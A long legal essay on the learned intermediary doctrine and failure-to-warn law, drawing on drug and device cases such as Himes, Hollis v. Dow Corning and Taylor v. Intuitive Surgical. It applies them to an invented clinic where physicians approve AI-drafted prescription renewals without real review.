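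This rule is widespread. JD Supra's *Dear Doctor Letters as the Next Warning* calls it "bedrock law" and lists decisions state by state. It also makes sense as a rule about causation, since a document can't influence somebody who never sees it. But it combines oddly with the rule on duty. Under a comment in an earlier Restatement that Reavley quotes, the manufacturer may assume that people will read and heed an adequate warning, yet when the warning is inadequate, the manufacturer may prove that this particular physician did not read it. A physician who never reads warnings therefore tends to protect the manufacturer either way.

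Legal claims over the same drug or device can have opposite outcomes depending on whether the patient's doctor reads manufacturers' warnings. In the Ninth Circuit case *Michelle Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2022), two patients claimed that the same model of electroconvulsive therapy machine had injured them. Marcia Benjamin's doctor testified that he did not "pay terribly much attention" to manufacturers' literature and could not recall ever receiving a letter about new risks. Her claim failed. Michelle Himes's doctor, Raymond Fidaleo, did pay attention to such letters and would have added a new risk to his consent form, so her claim survived for the time being. Benjamin's doctor had also said that he would tell patients about a serious new risk if somebody alerted him to it, but the court gave this no weight because it saw no plausible way for a warning to reach him.

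Some judges take a broader view of how a warning might reach a doctor. In *McCoy v. DePuy Orthopaedics*, a federal judge in California found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether a different warning would have changed a surgeon's decision to implant an artificial hip (HarrisMartin's *DePuy, J&J Denied Summary Judgment in Calif. Pinnacle Hip Action* (2024)). The surgeon had relied on knowledge shared among colleagues and only sometimes on the manufacturer's information, according to Midpage's *McCoy v. DePuy Orthopaedics, Inc*. Because the surgeon did sometimes use that information, the ruling is more a way around *Motus* than a contradiction of it. *Sterling* offers another way around *Motus*, since the manufacturer could have written directly to the doctors who ignored its product cards.

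### When the physician would have prescribed anyway

A claim can also fail because the physician would have prescribed the drug even after reading the warning. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit ended the lawsuit in which Owens had earlier explained Washington's version of the doctrine. David Dearinger had a brain bleed in January 2018 after taking Cialis, an Eli Lilly drug. His urologist had prescribed 20 mg tablets for use as needed in 2007 and switched him to 5 mg daily in 2015. The urologist testified that a different label would not have changed his decision to prescribe, which was enough to defeat the claim as it related to those prescriptions.

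Dearinger's family doctor, by contrast, said that with a different label he would not have prescribed Cialis to someone with Dearinger's family history of such bleeds. He had refilled the 5 mg prescription in 2017, but Dearinger stopped taking those tablets soon afterwards. He was the only physician a warning might have swayed, but his answer did not count because the court declined to extend Lilly's duty to doctors who were treating Dearinger but had not prescribed the tablets at issue.

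Neither doctor's answer shows how carefully he had thought about Dearinger when he wrote the prescription. A physician who had already weighed the risk and one who prescribes the drug out of habit may both say that a warning would have changed nothing, and the result for warnings causation is the same in either case.

### Himes and the patient's refusal

Fidaleo would have passed a stronger warning on to Himes, but he would still have recommended the treatment. Permanent memory loss "wouldn't stop" him, and he did not believe the therapy injured the brain, because his patients went back to normal life. The Ninth Circuit could not tell whether Himes still had a claim under California law, so it formally asked the state's Supreme Court what she had to show. One possibility was that a stronger warning would have changed her physician's decision to prescribe. The other was that the physician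 would have told her about the risk and that a prudent person in her position would then have declined.

Groban (2024), in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, wrote for a unanimous court that a patient may use either route. He drew on the law of informed consent, under which the physician recommends a treatment and the patient decides whether to have it. If only the physician's decision mattered, physicians would not need to inform patients.

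The new route is demanding because the patient must show that a prudent person would have refused the treatment even though the physician still advised it. Relevant facts include how severe the illness was, how well established the treatment was, and which alternatives the patient had tried. Himes had tried at least nine drugs and had several hospital stays before she had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy. Groban accepted that a prudent patient would rarely refuse a last resort that her physician thought necessary to save her life, but left the facts to the federal courts.

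He also refused to rely on what patients say they would have done, because an injured patient answers with hindsight and bitterness. Physicians' answers are open to a similar doubt, since a doctor defending an old prescription has a reason to say that nothing would have changed it. Yet courts often let that testimony settle the matter.

The learned intermediary doctrine still applies in California. A manufacturer of prescription drugs or devices owes its warning only to the physician, and failing to warn the physician does not create a new duty to warn the patient. If the manufacturer gives an adequate warning and the physician keeps it from the patient, the patient's claim is against the physician.

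Groban described in unusual detail what an intermediary is supposed to do. Physicians put risks in the context of the patient's condition, calm unwarranted fears, describe other treatments, summarize the medical literature and explain their recommendation. This is a good account of individual judgment in use, but that judgment enters the case only after a manufacturer has failed to warn, as a guess about what the physician would have said. A manufacturer that warned adequately does not have to show that any such conversation took place. Groban also left open whether an unread warning always breaks the chain of causation and how a physician's negligence in reading or passing on warnings would affect the analysis.

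### California courts since Himes

The Ninth Circuit (2024) sent Himes's claim back to the trial court in August, and in October the trial judge ruled that a jury should hear it. Fidaleo had said that he would add new warnings to his consent form, and there was evidence that Himes had never tried individual therapy and that experts disputed the long-term safety of electroconvulsive treatment. Drug & Device Law's *California District Court Punts on Learned Intermediary Causation Post-Himes* (2024) objects that nobody had offered Himes individual therapy, so a person in her position would not have known to choose it. But Groban listed available alternatives among the relevant facts and expected physicians to describe them, which weakens the objection.

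Manufacturers still have a strong defence when the doctor did not read the warning. In *Canty v. DePuy Orthopaedics* (September 2024), the surgeon could not recall relying on any statement or document from the manufacturer, although he had worked for it as a consultant. The judge held that a stronger warning could not have affected his decision or his conversation with the patient. Boranian, a defence lawyer, welcomed the ruling as an answer to the question about unread warnings that Groban had left open. The ruling came from a trial judge and does not bind other courts.

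*From Pharma to Produce* (Boranian and Johansen, 2026) lists five decisions since *Himes*, and only *Canty* ended the patient's warning claims. In *Robi v. Merck* (December 2024), a state court let a claim continue because Merck had offered no evidence that the physicians would not have passed on a stronger warning. A federal court in Massachusetts cited *Himes* in a case under Pennsylvania law. The older rule persists elsewhere. A decision quoted in Mondaq's *Using TwIqbal to Enforce Warning Causation in Learned Intermediary Cases* holds that the test under Alabama law is what the prescriber would have done with the information, regardless of what the patient would have decided.

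### The reviewer who checks nothing

At the invented clinic group, the physician could easily end up in Attix's position. Collier chose the dose under Attix's authority, much as the AI system drafts renewals that go out under the physician's authority. Suppose the developer has adequately warned the physician about the system's errors, and the physician approves a whole day's drafts without opening one. If a court applied the doctrine as Reavley did, the physician would have assumed the role of intermediary by taking responsibility for the patients, and the developer would have met its duty to warn. The doctrine would apply even though the physician reviewed nothing, so a ruling that it applies is not evidence that a review took place.

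Good results don't show that a supervisor is exercising judgment either. The trial judge in *Swayze* pointed out that Collier had given fentanyl thousands of times without serious consequences. When an assistant or an AI system is nearly always right, it is hard to notice that the supervisor is absent.

The unread-warning cases come closer to the facts, because lawyers in them ask physicians under oath what they read. But reading a warning is different from judging a patient. According to the trial court's *Order Granting Summary Judgment to Defendant*, Motus's doctor had learned about Zoloft from several sources, including articles and meetings at which drug company representatives spoke. He may have considered Motus carefully without looking at the label. Similarly, evidence about whether a reviewer read the developer's manual does not settle whether they examined the drafts, since a reviewer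 could ignore the manual and examine every draft, or study it and approve every draft unread.

Goldberg's argument is stronger against a software developer than it was against McNeil. Reavley thought it impractical for a drug company to find out which surgeons were supervising. A developer whose system records when physicians open drafts could tell from its own data which physicians were supervising, and might remove the batch-approval button remotely. Under the *Incollingo* rule, a jury could ask why a developer with such records did not change a warning that physicians ignored. But Reavley's other reason would still apply, because the physician would have taken responsibility for the patients.

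*Swayze* can still be a sensible rule for deciding who should pay, because courts can reasonably assign a task to the person best placed to do it, knowing that some people will neglect it.

### Malpractice law as the other safeguard

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that it doesn't need to hold the expert accountable because malpractice law does so separately. In *Rounds v. Genzyme* (2011), which Bexis quotes, a federal appeals court held that once the manufacturer had supplied a clear insert, the physician owed the patient a duty to read it and exercise judgment. Michael Swayze's family recovered money from the people who had failed him. On this view, releasing the manufacturer keeps responsibility with the physician, who could have prevented the error.

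For that to work, somebody has to sue the physician. The Dearingers, who had no lawyer for part of their case, sued only Lilly. Their doctors may have done nothing wrong, but the court was not going to decide that in a case against Lilly alone, and the Ninth Circuit held that the trial court had no obligation to suggest adding the doctors as defendants.

The patient also has to discover what the reviewer did. Collier could testify that Attix never asked about the dose, but a physician who approves 120 drafts an hour will probably not remember any particular one. The patient would need the software's record of whether the physician opened the draft, which the clinic group or the developer is likely to hold, if it exists. The patient would also have to prove that a careful review would have caught the error, which is difficult if the crucial test result was not on the screen. In that case the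 fault may lie more with the clinic group, whose duties are a separate matter. Finally, the reviewer must owe the affected person a professional duty, as a physician does but an insurer's untrained claims assistant may not.

Liability also has to change how experts work. Mississippi's surgeons were already liable for malpractice when Attix operated on Michael Swayze, yet unsupervised anaesthesia was routine there because the state had too few anaesthesiologists. Seven years after the operation, Arens testified that the situation was the same in every other state.

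## What the expert must be told

A manufacturer loses the protection of the learned intermediary doctrine if its warning to the physician is inadequate. Neither *Swayze* nor *Motus* depended on the quality of the warning, but other courts have ruled on what a manufacturer must tell a physician. Their rulings are relevant to AI review because even a conscientious reviewer needs to know what kind of mistake to look for.

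### Content, prominence and timing

A New York appeal court, in a decision posted on Leagle, asked whether a drug warning was "accurate, clear, consistent on its face" and whether it conveyed the risk with enough intensity. In *Martin v. Hacker*, Hancock (1993) applied New York law to the death of Eugene Martin, who became severely depressed while taking two blood pressure drugs and allegedly killed himself as a result. He held that the package inserts had warned physicians sufficiently about drug-induced depression and suicide, so there was nothing for a jury to decide.

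A warning's position on the label matters too. Federal rules recommended a fixed order of sections, and the court in *McFadden v. Haritatos* read the cautionary sections as running in descending order of importance: contraindications, warnings, precautions and adverse reactions. On that reasoning, a manufacturer that lists a grave risk among the adverse reactions may have failed to warn strongly enough, even if its wording was right.

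New York courts have also treated delay as a possible breach of the duty. Bayer knew of a possible link between its antibiotic Cipro and ruptured Achilles tendons for at least a year before a patient received the drug in October 1994, but gave no warning in that time. The appeal court found a real dispute about whether the label was adequate.

In Texas, a jury normally decides whether a warning is adequate, but a prescription drug warning is adequate as a matter of law if it "specifically mentions the circumstances complained of". The Fifth Circuit did not let the manufacturer win under this rule in *McNeil v. Wyeth* (2006). The label mentioned the kind of movement disorder that the patient had developed, but a jury could find that it misled physicians about how high the risk was for people who, like her, took the drug for a long time.

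### How salesmen can cancel a warning

By one estimate, the drug company Parke, Davis had warned the medical profession about its antibiotic Chloromycetin 85 to 90 million times by the late 1950s. The drug could save lives, but in some patients it apparently destroyed the bone marrow's ability to make blood cells, a condition called aplastic anaemia. In 1952 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a warning on the label, and the company wrote to 200,000 physicians.

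In 1958 a Californian doctor, John Wolf, prescribed the drug to Carney Love for a sore gum and later for bronchitis. She received 96 capsules in all, and Wolf ordered none of the recommended blood tests. She developed aplastic anaemia. Wolf knew of the danger from the labels, the company's letters and his medical training, so Parke, Davis argued that it had done its duty.

Pierce disagreed in *Love v. Wolf* (1964) because the company had meanwhile been promoting the drug through its 600 or 700 salesmen. Management told them that there was "no valid scientific proof" that the drug caused the anaemia, and that the FDA had cleared it without restricting the diseases for which doctors could use it. It instructed them to pass the company's position on to doctors. Pierce thought these statements may have been literally true but were not the whole truth. Wolf testified that the salesmen had presented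 the drug in 1958 as "not as bad as it had appeared in 1952", and that this partly influenced him. Pierce held that if promotion induces a doctor to disregard a warning, the company has in effect withdrawn the warning.

Pierce added that the company would be liable only if its promotion had caused the doctor to overprescribe. He also accepted that its officers sincerely believed in the drug, but this did not help their case. The court ordered a new trial because Love's lawyer had behaved outrageously throughout the first one, and Parke, Davis lost the second trial too.

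Sullivan (1973), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co*, confirmed the rule. Phyllis Stevens died in 1965 after her surgeon, Dr Beland, gave her six courses of Chloromycetin following a lung operation. The company handed out calendars and rulers bearing the drug's name, but its salesmen gave no spoken warnings, and its entry in the 1962 edition of a standard drug reference book mentioned no dangers. The most detailed warning was in the package, which went to the pharmacist, and Beland testified that he had no access to it. Sullivan noted that the wording the FDA requires may be only a minimum.

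Beland also testified that he had known about the danger all along. Sullivan gave two reasons why this testimony, unlike the doctor's in *Motus*, did not defeat the claim. The jury could disbelieve Beland, because salesmen had visited him and he had read journals that carried the advertisements. Even if he did know, the company could foresee that its campaign would "consciously or subconsciously" lead informed doctors to prescribe the drug when they shouldn't. Sullivan's picture of an expert is more realistic than the one in *Marcus*.

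### The Canadian test

In *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), Canada's Supreme Court went further and asked how the expert's knowledge compares with the manufacturer's. Michelle Himes's lawyers put the decision before the California Supreme Court in *Petitioner's Motion for Judicial Notice* (Esfandiari, Alarcon and Wisner, 2022).

Susan Hollis received breast implants in 1983 on the advice of her surgeon, John Birch. She then trained as a baker, which involved vigorous upper-body movement. In 1985 she found a lump, and another surgeon discovered that the right implant had ruptured. Dow had told surgeons in a 1976 brochure that "abnormal squeezing or trauma" could conceivably rupture an implant. Dow first warned in 1985 that ordinary activities such as vigorous exercise could also do so.

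Dow had reason to say this earlier. Doctors sent it 78 reports of unexplained ruptures between 1975 and 1984, at least 48 of them by late 1983. By 1979, its own researchers had concluded that material from an implant could probably travel to the lymph nodes and cause inflammation there. Dow's lawyer could not explain why the company had waited more than two years to tell doctors about the unexplained ruptures.

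Writing for the majority, La Forest accepted that Birch could be a learned intermediary, but held that a manufacturer discharges its duty to the patient only when "the intermediary's knowledge approximates that of the manufacturer". Dow argued in effect that it had no duty to warn until it had reached firm conclusions about the ruptures. La Forest replied that Dow should have been concerned because it could not explain the ruptures, and that manufacturers must keep doctors informed even of developments the manufacturers consider inconclusive. The two dissenting judges agreed with this account of the duty but disagreed with the majority about causation.

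This test is stricter than the usual American ones, which start from the wording of the warning. Dow's 1976 brochure did mention rupture, so under the Texas rule the company could at least have argued that it had named the harm. Under La Forest's test, the undisclosed reports were enough to defeat Dow. As Canadian Lawyer's *Duty to warn* explains, the intermediary has to be genuinely "learned". Hollis also did not have to prove what Birch would have done with a better warning, although patients in most American courts must prove this about their doctors.

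But the Canadian test governs only what the manufacturer tells the expert. If Dow had warned Birch fully and Birch had kept the information to himself, Dow would have escaped liability. Rodrigue, Worden and colleagues (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, confirm that drug and medical device manufacturers in Canada can still rely on the doctrine if they warn the intermediary adequately.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

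La Forest drew on an earlier Canadian case about a fast-drying floor sealer. Three labels on the container warned that the sealer was flammable. The buyer, an engineer, read them and turned down his thermostat so that the furnace would not start, but he left its pilot light burning, and the fumes exploded. The manufacturer was liable because none of the labels mentioned pilot lights. La Forest concluded that a general warning will rarely be enough for a serious danger.

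A notice that an AI system "can make mistakes" is a general warning of this kind, and so, less obviously, is an accuracy figure. Suppose the developer in the invented clinic tells physicians that its drafts of prescription renewals are 95% accurate. That is consistent with the following results for 1,000 drafts:

| | Ordinary cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
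| Accuracy | 97% | 77% | 95% |
| Wrong drafts | 27 | 23 | 50 |

The hard cases are a tenth of the drafts and contain almost half of the errors. A physician with time to examine 100 drafts closely could catch up to 23 errors by choosing the hard ones, but would come across about five by choosing at random. So knowing which cases are hard is very useful, and the 95% figure doesn't identify them.

The physician must also be able to apply the description of the hard cases. "Patients whose kidney function has fallen since the last renewal" is useful if the test results are on the screen, but "inputs unlike the training data" is not, because the physician has never seen that data. A warning about hard cases should not lead the physician to reject them all, since 77 of the 100 drafts are right.

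An average can also hide what kind of error the system makes. If 50 of the 1,000 patients need a different dose, a program that renews every prescription unchanged is 95% accurate but wrong for all 50 patients for whom the review matters.

### A system card and a device label

Developers of large AI models publish system cards or model cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits if they publish such a document and meet other conditions.

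OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, since followed by cards for newer models, shows the kind of information a reviewer can get from such a document. OpenAI measured the model's hallucination rate, the share of its factual claims that contain errors. On prompts resembling those of real users, the version that reasons before answering had a rate 65% lower than an earlier model, o3. OpenAI also reported better results on a test of medical conversations, and noted that its models do not replace a medical professional and are not intended to diagnose or treat disease.

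This would not help the clinic's physician decide which drafts to distrust. The 65% figure compares two models, averaged over many kinds of question, so the physician can learn little from it about kidney patients. The remark about medical professionals applies equally to every medical answer, much as the labels on the sealer applied to every kind of flame. OpenAI can't test its model on the records of a clinic it doesn't know about. A company that builds prescription software on such a model could test it on those records, and is better placed to write the specific warning. The physician may not see the system card anyway, just as Beland did not see the warning that went to the pharmacist.

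Medical device labels are written for a particular use and can be more specific. In 2025 the FDA cleared Tempus ECG-Low EF, software that reads an electrocardiogram for signs that the heart's main chamber is pumping out too little of its blood with each beat. Under its indications for use, clinicians should apply it to patients aged 40 or over who are at risk of heart failure and interpret the result together with other tests, symptoms and medical history. They should not let a negative result rule out further investigation of high-risk patients.

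That last instruction is a useful warning to a reviewer because it identifies one type of output, in patients whom a cardiologist can recognise, and implies what to do next. Within that group, however, the physician gets little further help, because the software gives only a yes or a no. A recording that just missed the threshold gets the same negative result as one that was nowhere near it.

### Failures that nobody can predict

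A developer cannot describe hard cases it has not found. American law generally does not hold manufacturers liable for failing to warn of risks that nobody could have known about. *Carlin v. Superior Court* (Mosk, 1996) applied this limit to prescription drugs in California. A patient can sue over a missing warning only if the danger was known or science could reasonably have revealed it at the time.

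AI errors are hard to place on either side of this line. A developer usually knows roughly how many mistakes its system will make, but not where they will occur. The polio vaccine's risk in *Reyes* was similar, but an AI developer can often learn more by testing. If the developer could have found the problem with kidney patients by sorting its existing test results by kidney function, it would struggle to argue that the risk was unknowable.

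Dow's unexplained ruptures suggest that, in the meantime, a developer should report the failures it cannot explain and admit that it cannot explain them. Dow learned of the ruptures from letters that doctors chose to send, fewer than eight a year. A developer whose software records every correction physicians make in every clinic could notice a pattern much sooner, and under a continuing duty to warn it would have to disclose that pattern. It might also have to issue a new warning after each update, since a new version may correct old errors and introduce others.

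La Forest's test can be met even when the developer has no idea where its system fails. A physician who has been told everything then knows as much about the failures as the developer does, so the intermediary's knowledge approximates the manufacturer's. But no warning would help that physician tell a good draft from a bad one. Disclosure can share only what the developer knows, so finding the errors would depend on the physician examining each patient's record.

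### Telling reviewers that the system is better than they are

Developers have a reason to advertise that their systems outperform professionals, and sometimes the claim is true. Even a true claim could do harm. Suppose the clinic's physicians, deciding without AI, would be right in 90% of both ordinary and hard cases. Out of 1,000 renewals, they would get 100 wrong, while the system would get 50 wrong. A salesman could truthfully tell them that the system makes half as many mistakes as they do.

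A physician who believes this and approves every draft lets 50 errors through. One who accepts the drafts in ordinary cases but decides the 100 hard cases independently lets 37 through, because the physician makes 10 errors in the hard cases and the system makes 23. Only the second physician is a real check, but the advertising encourages physicians to approve everything.

*Love* and *Stevens* give patients an argument here. Pierce did not require the salesmen's statements to be false, and Sullivan did not require the doctor to be ignorant of the danger. A developer may have cancelled its own warning if its manual tells physicians to examine every draft but its sales staff tell them the system is more reliable than their own judgment. The patient would still need evidence that the promotion influenced the physician. Love had Wolf's own testimony, and Stevens's family had a physician who testified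 that the company's advertising had contributed to doctors' misuse of the drug.

But promoting AI differs from promoting Chloromycetin, because deferring to an accurate AI system may reduce the total number of errors, while prescribing that drug for minor infections exposed patients to a deadly risk for little benefit. In this example, accepting every draft leads to half as many errors as physicians make working alone, and a developer could reasonably say that hiding this would be misleading. The developer should probably report results for ordinary and hard cases separately, which would give physicians good reasons to trust the system most of the time and to look harder at some of its drafts. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a warning about automation bias itself would make physicians more careful.

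### When federal approval fixes the label

In *Stevens*, the FDA's requirements were only a minimum. Under some federal statutes they are also the maximum, because federal law overrides state law (preemption), and a state jury's verdict that a label needed another warning may conflict with the federal decision to approve the label.

FDA approval of a drug's label gives makers of brand-name prescription drugs only limited protection from lawsuits over inadequate warnings. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Diana Levine, a musician who lost her forearm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the label, but its regulations let the company strengthen a warning without waiting for permission. The company could therefore have obeyed both federal and state law, and there was no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected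 a stronger warning.

The court reached the opposite result for a pesticide in June 2026. John Durnell blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, and a Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because its maker, Monsanto, had not warned him. According to the law firm Dechert (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that federal pesticide law barred the claim. That law forbids states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. The two dissenting justices thought Monsanto could have added a cancer warning without the agency's prior approval.

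The majority in *Durnell* relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which matters more for AI because it concerned medical devices. The court held in *Riegel* that premarket approval, the FDA's most thorough review of a device, blocks state claims that would impose different safety requirements. Dechert points out that the *Durnell* majority also listed similar clauses for over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. The firm advises companies in regulated industries, including medical devices, to look for ways to use the ruling.

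Most AI devices are probably outside this protection for now. They usually reach the market through 510(k) clearance, a lighter process in which the FDA checks that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Tempus's software was cleared this way. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that 510(k) clearance generally does not block state claims, because the FDA has not set safety requirements for the particular device. Software that drafts prescription renewals may never go through premarket approval either, and if it doesn't, its developer could not rely on *Riegel*.

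If an AI device received premarket approval, a patient would find it much harder to argue that the label should have identified the hard cases. A court could dismiss that claim without considering whether a reviewer could tell which outputs to distrust. Durnell objected that labels would lag behind new safety information, and the majority answered that the pesticide agency has its own ways to address that problem, including continuing monitoring, disclosures by manufacturers and petitions from outsiders. That answer would be less reassuring for AI software whose errors change with each update, unless the FDA required the developer to report new failures and update the label as quickly as the software.

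## When a maker may rely on an organisation to protect others

The clinic group in the invented example controls its physicians' caseload, training and authority to refuse a draft, but the developer has so far warned only the physicians. Two lines of cases deal with organisations in this position. In the first, the Washington Supreme Court held in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017) that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. In the second, mostly about industrial materials, courts have decided when a supplier may rely on the buyer to protect other people.

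### A surgeon's first unsupervised operation with a robot

In September 2008, Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's prostate at Harrison Medical Center using the da Vinci System, a remotely controlled robot that operates through small cuts in the patient's skin. Bildsten had removed 80 to 100 prostates by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under a proctor's supervision. Taylor's was his first robotic operation without a proctor.

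Experts later testified that surgeons do not become confident with the robot until they have completed 150 to 250 procedures. The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, required two proctored operations as part of its training. Each hospital then set its own standard for allowing a surgeon to use the robot, a process known as credentialing. Harrison required two proctored operations, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four.

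Intuitive recommended simple cases for a surgeon's first unproctored operations. It also advised surgeons not to use the robot for prostate surgery on patients who had a body mass index of 30 or more or had already had lower abdominal surgery, and it warned that the patient must lie tilted steeply head-down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had already had three lower abdominal operations, and Bildsten did not put him in the steep position because of his weight. Bildsten knew that Taylor "was not an optimal candidate". During the operation Taylor's rectal wall tore, and he then developed respiratory failure, kidney failure and an infection. He could no longer walk without help, and he died about four years later. A doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

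The surgeon, his partner, their practice and the hospital settled, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. A jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. Taylor's widow, Josette, appealed because the trial judge had refused to tell the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital.

### Why the hospital needed its own warning

Owens ordered a new trial. Washington's product liability statute requires adequate warnings "with the product", and the hospital had bought the product. The hospital also had its own duty to its patients. Washington's courts had earlier made hospitals liable for failing to ensure that their medical staff were competent, partly to give hospitals a financial reason to do so. A hospital that does not know a robot's dangers cannot sensibly decide how much supervised practice to require. Owens compared the hospital to an airline,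 which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do.

Intuitive argued that under the learned intermediary doctrine it had to warn only the surgeon. Owens replied that a surgeon is an intermediary for the patient but not for the hospital, because surgeons have no duty to pass warnings on to the hospital. The hospital was itself a "gatekeeper", because it decided which surgeons could use the robot.

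The state's hospital association took Intuitive's side. It argued that the manufacturer had to warn only the physician, because a hospital is not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. Owens agreed that hospitals are not best placed to choose treatments, but answered that they can still monitor and control how their physicians perform. One reason hospitals did not want this duty owed to them might be that an organisation that receives a warning may later have to explain why it did nothing.

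Madsen, dissenting, agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital but thought only the hospital could sue if Intuitive breached it. In Madsen's view, Josette Taylor was trying to recover from the manufacturer for careless credentialing, a claim she had already settled with the hospital.

In *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, Miller (2017) reports that the vote was 6–3 and objects that the majority never explained how a warning to the hospital could have helped Fred Taylor. Miller, then a lawyer in private practice, argues that hospitals assess a surgeon's general training and abilities and do not choose operations for particular patients. That describes credentialing fairly, but a warning could still have helped. A hospital that knew of Intuitive's advice could have required more proctored operations, or barred surgeons from operating on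 high-risk patients in their first few unproctored cases. Whether Harrison would have done either is a question of warnings causation.

Josette Taylor was also not certain to win the new trial. Because Bildsten had ignored very specific warnings, Owens allowed the jury to consider whether his negligence was a "superseding cause" that cut off Intuitive's liability. Washington courts let a jury consider this when a manufacturer has provided warnings but did not foresee that the user would ignore them.

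By the same reasoning, the developer of the renewals software would have to tell the clinic group, as well as its physicians, that the system makes mistakes with patients whose kidneys are failing. Only the group can change the caseload in response. But Owens relied on the wording of one state's statute and stressed that the robot was extremely complex and inherently dangerous. A court might not see prescription software that way. The ruling also concerns only the duty to warn, so it does not settle what a manufacturer must do if the hospital reads the warning and still asks for only two proctored operations. Bennett Bigelow & Leedom's *Dangerous Medical Device Manufacturers Owe Legal Duty to Warn Hospital* criticises the ruling for giving manufacturers little guidance on how to investigate or question a hospital's credentialing.

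### The sophisticated intermediary rule

Most cases about buyers that may not act on a warning involve chemicals, sand or asbestos. Courts start from comment n to section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), which covers suppliers that warn the buyer but not the people the product may eventually hurt. Under the comment, a warning to the buyer is enough only if it gives "reasonable assurance" that the information will reach those whose safety depends on it. The comment also states that "modern life would be intolerable" if people could never rely on others to do their duty.

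The California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016) turned the comment into a defence with definite requirements. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled cement pipe between 1969 and 1979. The pipe left a dusty residue and had no warning label. Its manufacturer, Johns-Manville, used asbestos, including traces of crocidolite, the most toxic form. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite to Johns-Manville. In 2011 doctors diagnosed Webb with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by inhaling asbestos.

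Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn Johns-Manville, the country's oldest and largest maker of asbestos products, which had known of asbestos hazards since the 1930s. The jury still found Special Electric liable for failing to warn, and assigned it 18% of the fault and Johns-Manville 49%. The trial judge overturned the verdict, but the appeal courts disagreed with that decision.

The California Supreme Court held that a supplier cannot rely on a buyer's knowledge alone. The supplier must prove that it adequately warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others. Special Electric struggled to prove any of this. Witnesses disagreed about whether the bags of crocidolite carried warnings, and no evidence showed that Johns-Manville knew how much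 more dangerous crocidolite was than other asbestos. One of Special Electric's own salesmen had told customers it was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had ever relied on Johns-Manville to warn people like Webb.

To decide whether reliance was reasonable, the court took three factors from the later Restatement (Third):

- **The gravity of the risk.** This includes both how serious the harm could be and how likely it is. A supplier of something extremely dangerous may have to ask what the buyer does about warnings.
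- **The likelihood that the buyer will pass the warning on.** Its knowledge, its reputation for care and any legal duty of its own all matter. So do its motives, because a manufacturer may keep quiet about an ingredient if a warning would put off customers.
- **The feasibility of warning people directly.** A company that sells packaged goods can print a warning on the package, but one that delivers a raw material by the truckload often cannot reach the eventual users.

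A buyer can also protect people by acting on a warning. In *Persons v. Salomon* (1990), which the California Supreme Court discussed with approval, a manufacturer of ski bindings had told a rental shop that the bindings did not work with certain untreated boots and explained how to recognise and treat those boots. The manufacturer could reasonably rely on the shop to warn skiers and take steps to prevent the harm. The clinic group is in a similar position, since its main job is to give physicians the time and information to catch errors rather than to pass warnings on to patients.

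Not every state follows the California version. According to the American Law Institute, Utah's Supreme Court judges suppliers that rely on an intermediary by whether they acted reasonably in the circumstances. In a decision published by New York Courts (2018), an appeal court refused to recognise the rule in a case brought by injured workers, although the trial judge had called it "tailor-made" for their situation.

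### How this differs from relying on a physician

The California Supreme Court described the learned intermediary doctrine as a related rule, but it requires manufacturers to prove much less. A drug company that has adequately warned the prescriber does not have to show that it relied on the prescriber or that relying was sensible. In *Swayze*, for example, the manufacturer won even though surgeons routinely left the anaesthetic to nurses. Courts presume that physicians will do their jobs, whereas a supplier of asbestos has to prove, usually to a jury, that it had good reason to trust its buyer.

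The sophisticated intermediary rule therefore comes closer to testing whether the protection works. But it depends on what the supplier could reasonably believe, and a supplier can reasonably trust a buyer that is failing to protect people. *Hoffman v. Houghton Chemical Corp* (Marshall, 2001) describes such a buyer. In March 1989 an explosion at Gotham Ink, a factory in Massachusetts, killed two workers. One, Remolindo Hoffman, had been pumping a flammable solvent into a rusty drum, and the jury could have found that the drum stood on an ungrounded dolly. A static spark ignited the vapour. The suppliers had sent Gotham safety sheets about sparks and the reuse of drums. Gotham had grounding equipment and held safety meetings, but it was lax about enforcing the precautions.

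The suppliers won. Marshall reasoned that a company delivering chemicals in bulk rarely controls its customer's daily safety practices and cannot constantly monitor the customer's workforce. No evidence showed that these suppliers knew Gotham was ignoring their advice. Marshall also approved the trial judge's instruction that jurors consider whether the suppliers had any reason "to anticipate any negligence or other fault" by Gotham.

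### When the developer can see that approvals take two seconds

Suppose the clinic group's physicians approve most drafts two seconds after opening them, although the schedule still allows 30 seconds. The developer has warned both the physicians and the group that the system sometimes renews a dose that is too high for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The developer's usage logs record every approval time, but the developer does nothing about the fast approvals. A physician approves such a renewal in two seconds, and the patient is hurt.

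Under the learned intermediary doctrine as Reavley applied it in *Swayze*, the logs would probably make no difference. The developer has also warned the organisation, as *Taylor* would require. If the sophisticated intermediary rule applied instead, the developer would have to prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the clinic group to make the review work.

No court in these cases has held that usage logs make a maker's reliance unreasonable. None of the cases involved software or a person reviewing its output, so the argument below goes beyond what the courts decided.

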